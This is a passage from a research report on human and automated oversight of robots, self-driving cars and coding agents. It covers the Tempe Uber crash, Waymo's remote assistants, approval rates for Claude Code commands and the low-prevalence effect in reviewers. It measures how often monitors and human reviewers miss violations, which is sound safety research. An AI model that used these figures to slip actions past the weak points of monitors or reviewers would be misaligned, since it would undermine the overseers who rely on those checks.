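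The result supports asking a separate question about the instruction before the arm moves, instead of relying on the model to raise the issue while it controls the arm. But that question also prompted a safety judgment more directly than the control prompt did, and Grover didn't test whether a safety reminder in the control prompt would have worked as well.

The sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of hazardous instructions declined runs from 80% to 100%, and even that comes from counting five repeats of the same task as separate evidence. Grover tested only one model and one robot, and the wording of each instruction pointed to its hazard. Grover also ran the check on recorded images rather than in a working control loop. RoboHarm, an earlier robot test that Grover cites, provides some evidence of the model's willingness to act, since the model refused only 2 of 100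 harmful instructions there.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) distinguishes safety measures that apply during planning, while the policy chooses actions, and while the robot carries them out. A household robot needs both a planning check and a distance monitor. Asking beforehand whether an instruction is safe is a planning check, and it would rightly allow "clear the cups" even if the arm later passed too close to someone. A distance monitor could catch that approach, but it would not flag the arm putting a knife in a toy basket while everyone was at a safe distance.

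### Leaving people a smaller question

Monitors can also help people decide which runs to examine. Since robustness measures how close a run came to the limit, a program can sort 1,000 recorded runs and show a reviewer the ten with the lowest values. If ten runs broke the distance rule and the measurements are exact, the reviewer will see all ten violations. Ten runs chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one.

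Reviewers can use the runs that came close to a violation to judge whether the limit is strict enough. For example, if the arm passed 0.52 m from someone while carrying a full kettle, its owner can decide whether that was too close. In a simulator, a program can search for more such cases by moving a chair, running the policy again, and keeping the new position if the robustness falls. When there are several constraints, the program should rank runs separately for each, because a margin in metres is not comparable with one in newtons. Reviewers should also see some randomly chosen runs, since this search cannot reveal violations of a constraint that nobody has written.

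People can also write assertions for a program to test. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues present C4RL, a tool that tests the reasoning of an agent that plays a strategy game. The agent plans by predicting what will happen after each possible move. A user writes a condition that those predictions should never meet, and C4RL finds every prediction that meets it.

The agent's developers tried the tool on a game that the agent had lost. Bases in this game can never regain health, so they searched for predictions in which the health of one enemy base rose by more than 5 points. The tool found 26,540 such predictions out of 103,520. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other programs, so its win rate had given little sign of this fault.

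Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course then used the tool to write assertions in a two-hour session that began with a 30-minute tutorial. The researchers judged that 98 of the 126 assertions followed from the game's rules, 12 described things that were usually true, and 16 were wrong. About two-thirds of the usable assertions were original rather than adapted from the examples provided. One student wrote that an agent whose base has no health left should have no chance of winning in that part of the map, and found that the agent's predictions broke this rule.

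This is encouraging evidence that people with some technical training can write useful assertions. But the study had no comparison group, and it didn't measure what share of the agent's faults the students found. Writing more assertions also didn't guarantee broader coverage. One student wrote 41 usable assertions that mostly checked whether values were within their limits, while another wrote only 13 but covered ten kinds of fault.

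The assertions tested the agent's predictions rather than its actual moves, and the tool works only with agents that plan using quantities people can interpret. A program could instead test assertions against a robot's recorded movements, much as Amitai and colleagues' query tool searches recorded clips. This would work with any kind of policy. Writing down one thing that must never happen may be easier than judging whether a whole specification is complete, but people can still forget an important assertion.

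### When people and monitors disagree

Having people review only flagged runs saves a lot of work but can miss violations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a violation, and a monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. It flags 90 violating runs and 495 clean ones, so the reviewer examines 585 runs and never sees the other ten violations. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the violations in those runs and can dismiss any flag, 54 of the original 100 violations remain flagged.

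The table compares this arrangement with others, assuming that each reviewer catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of clean runs, and that everyone's errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Violations caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 20% |
| Monitor alone | 90% | 5% |
| Reviewer can dismiss the monitor's flags | 54% | 1% |
| Monitor and reviewer judge separately, second reviewer settles disagreements | 79% | 6% |
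| Flag the run if either the monitor or one reviewer does | 96% | 24% |

A reviewer would probably do better than 60% on flagged runs, because the monitor can mark the right moment. But if the monitor measures distance better than people can, it makes little sense for reviewers to overrule it by eye. They would be more useful checking whether its sensors missed someone or whether the rule suits the situation.

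Evidence on how people handle conflicting advice comes from other fields. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and judging news headlines. People adopted an AI system's answer 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their own judgment, and 20% of the time when it contradicted them wrongly.

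People therefore mostly kept their own judgment, whether or not the advice was right. Treating 34% as the hit rate and 20% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.43, so people were poor at telling when to change their minds. Reviewers might defer more to a monitor that shows an exact distance, but these data can't show this.

Berger and colleagues compared this kind of advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. They calculated the procedure's accuracy from judgments that people had already made without AI advice. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people advice, with a pooled improvement of about 4.5 percentage points.

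The improvement came from cases where the AI system was right. When it was wrong, independent judging was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. The second person rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time, partly because cases that mislead the system also tend to mislead people. This matters when a monitor misses a violation, because two reviewers would both have to notice it to overrule the monitor. If each reviewer catches 60% of violations, both would notice it only 36% of the time, even with independent errors.

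Independent judging also needs people who are better than chance at the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 further comparisons. All three involved spotting deceptive hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time. The participants in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment were wrong more often than right about unsafe specifications, so a second reviewer like them would often settle disagreements the wrong way. The method also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. That may be practical for reviewing recordings, but a supervisor cannot wait for another opinion while a gripper approaches someone.

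An organisation could ask a language model to review flagged cases instead. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a deliberate error. The models caught more than 99% of the errors. But some models rejected more of the correct recommendations when these came with a more detailed account of how the assistant that made them had supposedly checked them. The most affected model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. These results are not evidence about people, and the task was easier than many robot audits because the information needed to spot each error was always provided.

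## What has human supervision caught and missed outside the laboratory?

Much of the public evidence on supervision outside the laboratory comes from self-driving vehicles, because US investigators publish detailed reports on their accidents. The software in these vehicles combines learned networks with hand-written rules. Some vehicles carry a safety driver who watches the road and takes over when needed. Others have nobody at the wheel and send requests for help to remote staff. Programmers do a similar job when they approve software agents' commands, and one developer has published figures on how often they approve them.

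### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, whom Uber called the operator, had a clear view of the road and only this vehicle to watch. She could take over at once by steering, braking or accelerating. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to record unusual events on a tablet.

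The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the vehicle's data and a video of the operator. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
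| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
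| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber's system relied on the operator in the most urgent cases. If preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the system waited one second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. It gave no alert during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

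Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap of the same route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

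The 0.2 seconds' warning was too short for anyone to prevent the collision. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken control 3 seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. If she had responded to a collision alert at the same speed, the alert would have had to sound 5.1 seconds before impact, because the vehicle needed another 2.1 seconds to stop under maximum braking. She might have responded faster to an urgent alert, as drivers in simulators do.

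### What Uber knew about its operators

Before the crash, the operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a performance award a few months earlier. But the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of her at work, even though a camera in the vehicle recorded her on every trip.

Uber checked some recordings, usually after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because Uber checked so few recordings, 18 is a minimum, and the total number of operators who used their phones can't be estimated from it.

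Uber had also removed the second employee who, until autumn 2017, sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. Giving both jobs to one person let the company run more vehicles with the same staff. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the operator's workload and took away someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It explained that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails, and Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited speed to 25 mph. A new camera system alerted the operator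 and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

These changes make it more likely that operators are watching. However, a gaze-tracking camera can't detect whether an operator recognises a hazard, and the NTSB's report includes no test results showing how many hazards operators caught before or after the changes.

### Answering a driverless car's questions

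In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely help their driverless vehicles. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the replies with a report, *Remote Backseat Operators*. The replies mostly describe the job as answering questions. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares this help to the advice a dispatcher gives a human driver.

The table summarises six of the companies' letters.

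| Company | What remote staff may do | Response time or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No figure, but the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the road, if nobody answers |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | Signal takes 0.10 to 0.14 s to reach staff |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | No figure |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Total delay of a few hundred milliseconds |
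| Tesla | Give advice, change the vehicle's path, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | No figure |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Answers arrive within "a matter of seconds" |

The times are not comparable because May Mobility's covers only the signal from the vehicle, while Waymo's also includes the time a person needs to understand the situation and reply.

Motional's staff see what the vehicle's exterior cameras and other exterior sensors pick up, and usually help when it has stopped or is moving very slowly. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that nobody had used it outside training. All six companies say their vehicles normally drive themselves and can ask for help before proceeding.

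Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each if all were on the road. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles a week. That is about 34 rides and 340 miles of driving for every hour an assistant works, far more than anyone could watch.

Waymo doesn't expect its assistants to watch its vehicles. They wait in a general pool and return to it after answering a request, and the company says the requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions. Tesla's staff likewise connect to a vehicle only when its software assigns them a request. Like other robot-gated systems, these systems miss any violation that doesn't prompt the vehicle to ask for help.

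Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Such rules may keep people alert, but none of the six letters reports how often assistants answer correctly.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so state law required traffic to wait. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop.

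The Waymo then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet said why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

Supervision failed in Austin under easier conditions than in Tempe, where the operator had to notice the danger unprompted and within seconds. The Austin car was stationary in clear daylight, and its query to the human supervisor was about the fact that mattered. The car would have obeyed the law by staying where it was.

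Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice. In a 2024 video from the company, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. That safeguard works when the car can detect the hazard itself. It is likely to be weaker when the car can't determine whether a rule applies and requests help, because it then has little basis for recognising a wrong answer.

The assistant who gave this answer was in Michigan. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey had raised concerns about assistants working overseas. Moving the work to the United States would not have prevented this error.

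Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The Austin school district has continued to report violations. The bus in the January case carried cameras that record passing traffic, but few robots have anyone outside the company recording their violations like this.

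### Help after a collision

Remote staff can help after something has gone wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

The car had braked on its own, and the assistant became involved only after the impact. The assistant did what the job required, but this is not evidence that remote staff can prevent collisions.

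One of Uber's earlier incidents is closer to a successful catch. Between September 2016 and March 2018, an operator noticed an oncoming vehicle in the test vehicle's lane, took over to avoid it, and steered into a parked car. A count of accidents would include this event as a failure, even though the takeover may have prevented a head-on collision. Most successful interventions leave much less evidence because there is no accident to investigate.

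### What intervention records leave out

Companies that test self-driving vehicles often count disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. California has published the companies' reported counts for years. Either the person or the system may start a disengagement, and it may prevent an accident or turn out to have been unnecessary.

Even a correct count includes only what people caught. A log of 20 interventions, each of which prevented a violation, could mean that supervisors caught all 20 impending violations, or that they caught only 40% of 50 and the other 30 went ahead.

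The Tempe trip shows how little a count of takeovers can reveal. The operator took over once after an alert, 19 minutes before the collision, and once by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A count would include both takeovers but omit that she had spent a third of the trip looking down and that the second takeover came too late to matter.

Requests for remote help are a different kind of record because they show when the vehicle was uncertain. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This suggests its cars now handle such obstacles better, but a smaller share doesn't mean fewer requests overall. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, and that its cars resolve most of them before an assistant answers. Neither trend shows whether the cars made fewer mistakes when they didn't request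 help.

None of the six companies told Senator Markey how many requests for remote assistance it receives per mile or per trip. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, May Mobility called the figure confidential, and Waymo argued that the raw number is not material to judging its system. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge how much the vehicles depend on remote assistance. Markey's office argues that fully driverless vehicles need stricter safeguards for that assistance than vehicles with a human backup.

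To estimate what supervisors miss, someone has to search the recordings independently. Suppose reviewers examine a random sample of runs and find 30 actual or imminent violations, and the supervisor had intervened in 10 of them. The supervisor's estimated hit rate is then 33%. If the reviewers tend to overlook the same events as the supervisor, the true rate is lower.

Several companies review their remote staff's work. Tesla audits randomly chosen help requests to check whether staff took the right action, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens and searches a database for interactions they could have handled better. These checks could catch a wrong answer like the one in Austin. The companies would also have to review ordinary driving to find violations in which the car never asked for help.

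### Approving a software agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it. The user can read the command for as long as they like and only has to accept or refuse it, which should be easier than stopping a moving robot. But a programmer may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

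Users approved 97% of the commands Claude Code proposed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most commands are probably harmless. When the agent proposed a whole plan, users rejected 39%. They may have read plans more closely, but they may also have rejected some because they wanted a different result, not because the plans were dangerous.

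To measure what people missed, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Unless the researchers randomized the timing, some of this drop may come from differences between the people who saw few prompts and those who saw many.

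Anthropic compared the testers with its automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the check allowed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the program let through. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the program's. The commands that got past the program were therefore harder for people too. A human reviewer may add less to a good monitor than one would expect from the reviewer's overall hit rate.

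The comparison comes from a company promoting its automatic check. The published figures leave out how often the check or the testers blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so they give hit rates but not sensitivity. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a damaged file would have had no consequences for them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A language model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming commands, but notes that the automatic check still missed 11% of dangerous commands in the experiment.

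### From approving to interrupting

Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users' interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9% over the same range of experience.

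The two trends are compatible. Someone who has stopped approving each command can still watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, as a supervisor does in a human-gated robot system. Experienced users may be better at noticing trouble, or they may give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. Interruptions, like disengagements, don't show how many harmful actions users missed.

Robot supervisors have a different task from these users. Someone who doesn't know what a command does can find it hard to recognise as dangerous, whereas most people understand at once why a gripper should not approach someone's face. A robot also moves while the supervisor is thinking, and a collision can't be undone the way a lost file can be restored from a backup. The 13.6% therefore doesn't estimate how many violations a robot supervisor would catch.

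The comparison is closer when a robot stops and asks permission, as the Waymo in Austin did and as a cup-clearing arm might before reaching past someone. If nearly every previous request was safe, the person may approve the next one out of habit. The fall from 17% to 5% is a reason for the arm to ask only when the answer could change what it does.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

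These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots. If autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck, needs a supervisory function, that function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is working and where it is moving. It must also alert them to present or impending dangerous situations that require them to intervene. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The Regulation sets no limit on how many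 machines one person may supervise.

For driverless vehicles on public roads, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and switch off the automated driving. An accompanying ordinance sets requirements for the supervisor's qualifications. The supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is needed, and must contact the passengers after the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop. Most of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so the law doesn't rely on the supervisor to notice a failure that the vehicle doesn't report.

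None of these provisions sets a minimum detection rate or explicitly requires a company to test how many faults its overseers detect. Article 14 comes closest. It requires that people be able to detect anomalies, and a strict assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that they do. But a company could try to show compliance with a clear display, a stop button and a training certificate. Uber's operator had a clear view of the road, controls that responded immediately and three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that moved like jaywalking pedestrians.

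## How do experiments differ from real oversight, and does it matter?

Companies publish few figures on how many faults their supervisors catch, so estimates have to come mainly from experiments. The participants are often newcomers who spend an hour or so on artificial cases, many of which contain a fault. Some of these conditions probably make people look worse at oversight than experienced staff would be, and others better. Whether experiments overestimate or underestimate oversight matters because organisations already depend on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on people to evaluate them.

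### Training and knowledge of the job

Siu and colleagues treat everyone in their capture-the-flag experiment as new to the task, even the participants who knew formal methods. Such experts often work with specifications at a higher level and seldom practise deciding by hand whether a set of rules is good enough. They add, citing Vinter, that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and that years of experience best predicted accuracy. Hurley and colleagues likewise list the many complete novices in their study as a limitation.

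An experienced auditor would therefore probably score higher than 45% and 65%, though the evidence doesn't show by how much. Existing expertise made only a small difference in one study and no significant difference in the other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who rely on AI systems get less practice at the work and may lose the expertise they need for oversight.

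### Stakes and penalties

Participants in both studies earned money for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones. Siu and colleagues point out that a mistake in real validation could lead to an accident or to someone losing their job. They suggest testing penalties as well as rewards, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

Higher stakes might make people more careful, in which case the experiments would underestimate how well people catch violations. Studies of visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, give this idea limited support. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for the targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared affected performance more than its reward did. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the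 low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) had 48 drivers rate how dangerous road videos were, and compared the ratings with earlier data on which hazards other drivers had missed. When hazards were rare, those other drivers had missed even some very dangerous ones.

The penalties in a real job may also discourage intervention. A supervisor who stops the cup-clearing arm unnecessarily causes a visible delay, but when the arm passes 0.4 m from someone's face, usually nobody is hurt and nobody records it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. Higher stakes are therefore a weak reason to expect people to perform better at work.

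### Time per case

In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, drawing trajectories raised the time per specification from about two minutes to about four without significantly improving accuracy. In Benk and Miller's word-theme task, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received one, and overall accuracy again did not differ significantly. An auditor given a few more minutes per case would probably not do much better unless they used the time to look for different evidence.

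Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a software agent, reported checking less when time was short or when there was too much code to inspect efficiently. A person supervising a moving robot arm may have only a second or two. Experiments without a time limit therefore overestimate how well people catch violations during live supervision, even if they are a reasonable guide to auditing.

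### A clear rule in a simple world

Hurley and colleagues used an exact definition of winning on a simple grid so they could score answers objectively. Real intentions, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", are harder to define, and real surroundings are more complicated. The researchers argue that if people struggle to validate such a simple intention, they will probably do worse with harder ones.

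That is a reasonable inference for written specifications, but reading coordinates is an unnatural way to judge distance. Someone watching the cup-clearing arm can see the person and the gripper, and has a lifetime of practice at judging whether an object is about to hit someone. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well people notice an obvious near-collision, and overestimate how well they can validate the rules for a busy kitchen.

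Faults also differ in how visible they are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and missed defects that produced no visible error. They were confident because they had run checks, but the checks were not designed to reveal a particular fault. An auditor who watches 50 ordinary rollouts could make the same mistake if the arm misbehaves only when holding a kettle.

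### When violations are rare

Half of the cases in the capture-the-flag experiment were invalid, whereas a robot ready for use might break a constraint in one run out of a hundred. The prevalence, or share of cases that contain a violation, affects how likely a flagged case is to contain one, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

Take the earlier reviewer, who catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of clean runs, and give them 10,000 rollouts to judge.

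| | Half of the runs violate | 1% of the runs violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 3,000 | 60 |
| Violations missed | 2,000 | 40 |
| Clean runs flagged | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Share of flags that are real | 75% | 2.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 79.8% |

With P for prevalence, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

P × H / [P × H + (1 − P) × F]

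If 1% of 10,000 runs contain a violation, someone has to recheck 2,040 flagged runs to find 60 of the 100 violations. At one minute per run, that would take 34 hours, and the other 40 violations would remain in the runs nobody rechecks. The reviewer's accuracy has gone up, but a person who never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way at both rates. But people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced prevalence from 50% to 1% in the original experiment, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

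*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40% to 60% of the displays contained a target with one in which 1% to 30% did, most often between 2% and 5%. When targets were rare, people more often answered that nothing was there. Their criterion for reporting a target was much higher, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or how well they could distinguish the targets, did not change significantly.

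The size of the shift is uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and the authors could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. They still expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

Such a shift can be a sensible way to avoid errors. Suppose a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false alarm. When half of the runs contained a violation, the best threshold under the earlier formula had the reviewer flag nearly everything. At 1% prevalence, the same formula gives β* = 99/10 = 9.9 and a criterion of about 2.1. The reviewer would then catch only about six of the 100 violations and wrongly flag about 41 clean runs. Keeping the original threshold would make sense only if a miss were about 72 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that wants people to keep catching rare violations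 therefore has to tell them how serious a miss is, and either accept many false alarms or find a way to raise the reviewers' sensitivity.

### Do professionals resist the effect?

Professional experience does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, in how far their criterion shifted.

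The clearest evidence from ordinary work comes from breast-cancer screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the prevalence at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in ordinary work, but 12% of the same cancers in the session.

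The radiologists missed more cancers in ordinary work than in the later test session, even though only mistakes in ordinary work could have harmed patients. The rarity of cancer may not be the only reason, because the radiologists may also have concentrated harder in a dedicated test session. Either way, the test session overstated how many cancers radiologists catch in ordinary work.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests of airport checkpoints, where items can get through for reasons other than a screener overlooking them on a screen, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rarity.

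### Feedback and recent failures

Feedback may make some laboratory results too pessimistic. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when people were told after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly every message confirms that nothing was there, and people come to expect nothing. In Song and Wolfe's driving task, the effect appeared only with feedback. Robot supervisors seldom learn whether each decision was correct, so their criterion may shift less. But radiologists rarely get immediate feedback either, and Evans and colleagues still found a large difference.

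Without feedback, people may even shift in the opposite direction. In some experiments, people classifying items one at a time widened a category as clear examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who no longer saw the arm come within 0.5 m of anyone might start flagging approaches to 0.6 m. This would add false alarms, although some could point to a limit that is too loose.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people found silent defects more often immediately after a visible failure. This effect weakened if the agent completed even one task correctly in between. An experiment in which half the cases are faulty reminds people to be suspicious more often than a reliable robot would.

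Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants did not know how often specifications for this kind of system were valid. Real users would have some expectation, perhaps based more on memorable examples than on actual rates. It is unknown how such expectations would combine with the affirmation bias, but people who expected nearly every specification to be valid might well miss a larger share of the invalid ones.

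### Length of the shift

Hurley and colleagues' sessions took most participants between 20 and 40 minutes, while some remote assistants for driverless vehicles work 12-hour shifts. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. People therefore probably perform worse at live supervision than short experiments suggest.

The effect on auditors may be smaller. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in experiments on sustained watching, people look for brief signals, whereas a screening image stays on display until the expert moves on. An auditor can likewise pause and replay a recording, but a live supervisor cannot. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* extends research on rare targets to moving displays, which are closer to the supervisor's job. A live supervisor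 may face both long hours and rare violations, and an experiment that tests each separately may underestimate their combined effect.

### Noticing a fault and being able to stop it

In the STL experiments, anyone who suspected a fault could answer "invalid" without consequences. A supervisor who notices a fault also needs permission to stop the robot, a working control, and the confidence to use it. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, these are separate requirements. To monitor an AI system, overseers need relevant information, and they have to detect signs of trouble in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take.

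The table applies the framework to the capture-the-flag experiment and to the paper's example of a radiologist using an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans.

| Requirement | Capture-the-flag participant | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | The layout and all the rules are on the screen | The scan, the areas the tool highlighted and its probability scores |
| Signs are detected | The participant has to think of a permitted plan that loses | The radiologist has to notice a bleed the tool missed or a false alarm |
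| Signs are interpreted correctly | One losing plan makes the specification invalid | The error may or may not endanger the patient |
| The person is able to act | Only has to choose an answer | Can override the tool and change the report |
| Action is feasible | Always | Depends on the time available for review |

The participants had all the information they needed, and most of their errors on unsafe specifications probably came from failing to detect a losing plan. Uber's operator in Tempe also had a clear view, and she had full authority to take over, but she was looking at her phone. Because the causes differed, neither better training in logic for her nor an eye-tracking camera for the participants would have helped.

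The experiment did not test the last two requirements, so treating every detected fault in results like these as prevented would be too optimistic. Suppose a supervisor notices 60% of impending violations in time but stops the robot in only 80% of those cases for fear of delaying the work. The supervisor then prevents 48% of the violations. Neither STL study provides evidence about how often supervisors stop the robot after noticing an impending violation.

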